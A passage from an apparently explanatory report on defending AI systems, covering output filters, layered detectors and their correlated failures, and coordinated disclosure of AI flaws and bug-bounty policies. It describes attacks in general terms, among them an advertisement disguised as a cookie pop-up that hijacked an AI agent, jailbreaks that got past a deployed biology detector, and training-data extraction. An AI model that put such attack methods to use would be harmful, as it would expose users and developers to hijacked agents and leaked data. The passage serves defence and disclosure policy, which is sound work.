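The test therefore shows that an exact filter reliably blocks exact copies. This helps protect passwords and access keys, though keeping them out of the model's instructions and letting a separate program use them is safer. A filter would protect the company's contract much less, because the assistant could reveal the price and terms in its own words.

The other defences also worked better together than the headline result suggests. When the researchers combined them all without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the leak scores were too low for any answer to have contained a complete credential.

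The company can avoid having to recognise secrets by checking a message's destination instead of its contents. A rule that the assistant may email only existing contacts works no matter how an attacker disguises the contract, unless the attacker controls one of those contacts' accounts.

### Redundant sensors and second opinions

Redundancy works well in Lohn's example of a self-driving car because a sticker on a stop sign may fool the camera but doesn't stop a laser sensor from detecting crossing traffic.

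Cross-checking works less well when the attacker controls everything the system checks. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie pop-up to get their AI agent to click on it. As defenses, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking other models for a second opinion. The code check stopped simple advertisements but not those that could change their own code. Other attacks altered the advertisement's pixels and got past the second opinions, even when the researchers accepted many false alarms.

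For the email assistant, having a second model read the same forged invoice is a weak check. Calling the supplier on a number the company already has is much stronger, because the attacker's email can't change that number.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company uses two detectors, and each misses 10% of attacks. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, their miss rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. In general:

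attacks that pass both = attacks that pass A × share of those that also pass B

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (they fail on the same inputs) | 10% |

Two detectors can miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard to detect, and each detector misses half of those and none of the rest. Each then misses 10% of all attacks. If they fail independently on the hard attacks, both miss a quarter of them, or 5% of all attacks. That is five times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets 25% of them past both detectors.

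The detectors' false alarms also add up. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless emails, and they flag different ones, the company has to deal with false alarms on 2% of harmless emails.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how much seven jailbreak defences on one model failed on the same harmful requests. Some requests were easier to get through than others, so even two runs of the same attack with no defence tended to succeed on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). No pair of defences failed together measurably more than that, though the measurements were imprecise. Among pairs that didn't include the strongest defence, a classifier, differences in difficulty between requests explained 71% of the overlap in failures.

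A company using all seven layers would have been relying mostly on that classifier, which reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The next best defence reduced it only to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the classifier 19% of the time.

Detectors from different companies don't necessarily fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found a similar pattern in pairs of AI judges from different vendors. The reliable way to test a set of layers is to send the same attacks through all of them together and count how many get through.

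## Responsible disclosure of flaws in AI systems

Superhuman could stop its email assistant from leaking mail because someone reported the flaw to the company. In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it to those who can fix it, then waits an agreed time before publishing the details. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces about 30 years of this practice in computer security. The practice suits coding mistakes, but many flaws in AI models are of other kinds.

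### The usual steps for software

1. A researcher writes privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
3. The vendor corrects the code and releases a patch.
4. If no patch appears by a deadline, the researcher publishes anyway.
5. If a patch does appear, the researcher gives users time to install it before publishing the details.
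6. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE number. The public entry names the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score, so a company can check whether it is exposed.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors only 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025, the team began a trial of announcing which product had a flaw, but not what the flaw was, within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). Researchers don't need to wait before disclosing malware, and an analysis of the malicious LiteLLM release was published on the day it appeared.

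Project Zero introduced deadlines because vendors were slow to release patches. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws since February 2015, of which vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Most vendors can evidently meet such a deadline, though the figures don't show how many would have been as quick without one.

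### A library flaw and a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds two flaws that affect the company's email assistant. One is a bug in the library that connects the assistant to its language model, and it lets an outsider run code on the company's server. The other is a jailbreak that works on the model itself.

| Step | Bug in the library | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Goes to the library's maintainers | Goes to the model's developer, and perhaps to rival developers and companies that use the model |
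| Confirmation | The attack code runs or it doesn't | The model may comply only some of the time |
| Fix | Maintainers correct the code | The developer retrains the model or adds a detector, and a reworded version may still work |
| Deadline | Ends when the patch appears | No clear date on which the flaw is fixed |
| Publication | Users learn that they must update | Most users have nothing to install, and anyone can copy the text |
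| Identifier | A CVE number tied to certain versions | Usually none |

Jailbreaks don't fit the usual disclosure process even at its first step, reporting the flaw to the developer, because the same text may work on several developers' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Researchers who had found such flaws repeatedly asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to send a report, and the answer was often several places, each with a different form.

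Confirming a flaw is harder because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Developers also change hosted models without showing customers a version number, so the problem may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

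It is also unclear when a jailbreak counts as fixed, because detectors usually make an attack rarer or more expensive without ending it.

Prompt injections sometimes fit the older disclosure process better. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) mentions that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run any code the attacker chose. Cursor's disclosure policy didn't mention AI, but the attack had a conventional result, and Cursor could change the software around the model. OpenAI and Google could likewise respond to the 2024 extraction attack by changing their interfaces.

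### Lohn and Hoffman's four differences

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes four ways in which flaws in machine learning differ from ordinary software flaws. It dates from March 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Flaws in AI systems are harder to patch than flaws in ordinary software. In a competition to protect image classifiers, the winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI once noticed a bug that affected GPT-3 but left it in place because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

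Many systems are also inherently vulnerable, in that the vendor knows about a weakness but can't or won't remove it. A fix can be expensive, make the model less accurate, or expose it to a different attack. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make one appear where there is none. Lohn and Hoffman compare such models to old, unsupported software. The British government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in it brings no security benefit. If governments applied that reasoning to AI, users might never hear about the risks they were taking.

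A flaw can be specific to one user. A phone that learns its owner's face may accept a fake image that no other phone would. Security teams normally find vulnerable machines by checking which version of a program each one runs, but that doesn't work if every copy of the model is different.

Finally, proof-of-concept attacks, which researchers build to show that a flaw is real, tended to be weak. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image classifier in most frames of a video, but one frame from the wrong angle would reveal it.

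Lohn and Hoffman concluded that researchers should inform users as well as vendors, because users will have to decide which risks to accept. They also concluded that researchers should include working attacks in their reports more often, because a security team may have no other way to test its own copy of a model and because such attacks were of little use to criminals.

The points about patches and inherent weakness apply well to language models, but the point about individual users applies only in part. Customers of a hosted model mostly share the same one, so a jailbreak that works for one customer will probably work for the rest. The point about users applies better to the model that the company trained on its own correspondence.

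### Working attacks on language models

The claim about weak attacks has held up least well. A painted pattern has to work despite changes in light and angle, but text reaches a language model exactly as the attacker wrote it, and anyone can paste it. The 2026 attack that got almost every harmful biology prompt past Anthropic's deployed detector was far more reliable than the attacks Lohn and Hoffman had in mind.

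Some text attacks are brittle. Prompt injections copied word for word from live websites rarely worked against AI agents, but they worked far more often after a program revised them. A particular attack text may therefore stop working soon after publication, while a method of producing new ones stays useful for much longer.

So the advice to include working attacks in reports should be limited for language models. It still makes sense to send a working attack privately to a developer, or to a company that has to test its own assistant, but publishing one is riskier than it looked in 2022.

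### Reporting flaws that aren't security bugs

The official definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that treats one group of applicants unfairly may not qualify, even if it does a lot of harm. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

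Developers would have to state a model's intent and scope in its model card, the document that describes the model. In one of the paper's examples, the model card for a malware detector lists a miss rate of no more than 10% of malicious files. Submitting 100 missed files wouldn't demonstrate a flaw, because the detector could miss that many out of 1,000 and stay within the stated limit. Missing 300 out of 1,000 typical malicious files would exceed it.

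The developer might reply that the 1,000 files weren't typical. The person who reported the flaw could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without publishing it. Cattell and colleagues also propose rerunning the submitted examples automatically, first to check the report and later to check that a new version of the model hasn't brought the flaw back.

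The scheme's obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card and can avoid being held to much by promising little. The paper describes one Mistral model's card as too sparse for the purpose. As a partial remedy, it proposes that a task come into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never intended that use. The paper announced a trial of the scheme but reports no results.

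Longpre and colleagues focus on getting reports to the right people. Their approach builds on a 2025 paper that Longpre also led, and it covers every kind of flaw, including hazards that haven't yet harmed anyone. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

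The FLARE-AI system is a single form with six required fields. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, government agencies and public databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which a coordination centre labels each report and interested organisations subscribe to labels. The paper's example is Meta subscribing to reports about its Llama 3.3 model.

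Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. But nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that any system that collects unfixed flaws in one place will attract attackers, which is partly why FLARE-AI doesn't store reports.

### What developers accept and pay for

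Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, as of 2025. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 36% of the companies. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
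|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they show fairly clearly that companies accept flaws they can describe as a breach of ordinary security and tend to reject those that consist of the model saying something it shouldn't. Google rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

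Those are fair reasons for not paying a bounty on every jailbreak, but weaker reasons for having nowhere to report one. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents in the study, while only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage may exaggerate that gap, since journalists hear about offensive chatbots sooner than about undisclosed data leaks.

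The leading developers have moved towards paying people who report the jailbreaks that worry them most. The table draws on the developers' own pages and on findings by Piao, Longpre, Cattell and their colleagues. The Microsoft entry dates from 2024.

| Developer | Accepts | Excludes or handles separately |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, and outside text that reliably hijacks a user's agent | Excludes general jailbreaks, but pays for universal biology jailbreaks in a private programme |
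| Anthropic | Security flaws and concerns about model safety | Has a separate form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats |
| Google | Security flaws, theft of a model and three of its four categories of prompt attack | Excludes jailbreaks and sends complaints about content elsewhere |
| Microsoft | Prompt injections that reach another user's private information | Excludes other prompt injections |

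OpenAI created its safety bounty for risks that don't count as security flaws. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a jailbreak that only gets the model to use rude language doesn't qualify. In 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made that programme permanent. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* sets out separate processes for universal jailbreaks and security flaws.

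Of the 33 bug bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Legal protection matters to researchers because testing someone else's system can look like hacking it. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest. Policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to say how soon the company would respond. The protection has limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for instance, excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions and requires researchers to obey all applicable laws. Longpre and colleagues point out that a few reports are themselves legally dangerous. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material,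 even keeping the evidence may be a crime, and few reporting systems explain what to do.

Secrecy terms can favour the developer. In its bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. But when Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets a deadline and normally publishes when that expires.

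### Whether to publish attack methods

The main argument for publishing flaws is that vendors may otherwise do nothing. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language software. They got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time. Publication also protects buyers from false confidence. Many detectors for adversarial images and prompt injections looked nearly perfect until other researchers published attacks on them. A company that knows its assistant is vulnerable can at least stop it from sending email.

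The main argument against publishing jailbreaks is that there may be no patch to wait for. When a researcher publishes a software bug after the patch is out, users who have installed the patch are already safe. But publishing a jailbreak can give everyone a working attack on the original model and on rival models whose developers haven't been told about it. Longpre and colleagues complain that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and blame this partly on how hard it is to find the right place to report them.

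How much to publish about a flaw, and how soon, depends largely on what readers can do with the information. Users of an email assistant can reduce its permissions, so they benefit from an early and fairly detailed warning about a prompt injection. They can do nothing about a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon. For that kind of flaw, a researcher can publish the success rate and the general type of attack, and send the jailbreak text only to developers.

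Researchers already compromise between full disclosure and secrecy. One group extracted a layer from OpenAI's models and published its method but withheld two of the measurements. Another got ChatGPT to reveal its training data, told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, as Cattell and colleagues describe.

### AI finds bugs faster than people can fix them

In 2026, the disclosure process for ordinary software came under strain because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. The affected programs include Linux and OpenSSL, which many AI systems depend on.

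Anthropic publishes running totals of the bugs its Claude models find in open-source software. These are the figures for the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, far below the 85% of Project Zero's reported flaws that vendors fixed within 90 days. The 12% should rise, since many of the reports were recent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Project Zero counted only fixes made by each deadline.

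The security firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, which suggests that most of the reports are worth reading. But the 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Also, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without the firms' review. Human review is the slowest step, and some confirmed bugs hadn't reached maintainers because nobody had time to report them.

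Maintainers have had a harder time with reports from people who don't check what their AI tools produce. curl, a program for transferring data, has billions of installations and a small team. Its lead, Stenberg (2026), describes reports with invented functions and crashes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He ended the project's bug bounty on 1 February 2026 to give people less reason to send them. The reports kept coming and got much better, but good reports take longer to assess. Each one takes between a few hours and several days, many are duplicates from people running the same tools, and many describe real bugs that aren't security flaws.

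Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before any fixes. The company sells security tools, so it has a reason to choose a striking case, but it is now far cheaper to find possible bugs than to have people review them.

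Google had the same problem on a larger scale. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty program for its own open-source software. Google said the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. It has promised an update in early 2027.

While bounties were closing, deadlines were getting shorter. The table shows how many days a vendor has before the finder publishes.

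| Finder | Reports in 2026 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 90 | 30 from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 | 45 from January 2027 |
| Project Zero | 90 | 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |

The Project Zero dates come from Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). The argument for the change is that other people now find the same bugs sooner. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that this is happening more often but gives no rate. Stenberg's duplicates also suggest this.

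Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of independently finding a given bug. Over three months the chance is about 6%, which may be an acceptable risk in exchange for a careful fix. If the monthly chance is 20%, it rises to about 49% over three months. A long disclosure deadline then mostly helps attackers who have already found the bug.

The argument for a shorter deadline works only if it brings the patch forward. If maintainers are overloaded, more flaws will become public, and so available to every attacker, before a patch exists. Anthropic accepts that the new deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It offers to send a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can also ask for 14 more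 days.

Anthropic has not always kept to its own 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 10 unpublished flaws that had passed the deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic confirmed that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay may well have been better for users than publishing on time, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder doesn't enforce it.

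Users are also slow to adopt patches. From January, Anthropic will normally publish full technical details of a flaw 30 days after its patch is released, instead of 45. Java projects without an update bot typically take more than three months to adopt a security fix, so most of them would still be vulnerable when the details were published.

One response is to let maintainers choose how many bug reports they receive. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a free service that sends unreviewed reports only to projects that ask for them. The new deadlines don't apply to those reports.

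### What the law and the Paris Call require

Existing law deals mainly with ordinary software. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a process for coordinated disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers, as Cattell and colleagues set out. In the United States, civilian government agencies, many federal IT contractors and makers of medical devices must also have such a process. These rules would cover many bugs in the software around a model, but they rely on a definition of vulnerability that many flaws in the model don't meet.

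Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues use "incident" to mean an event that has already done harm. By that definition, a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it wouldn't count.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding declaration, on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta didn't sign, so the declaration doesn't commit them to warning other companies about an attack that works on everyone's models.
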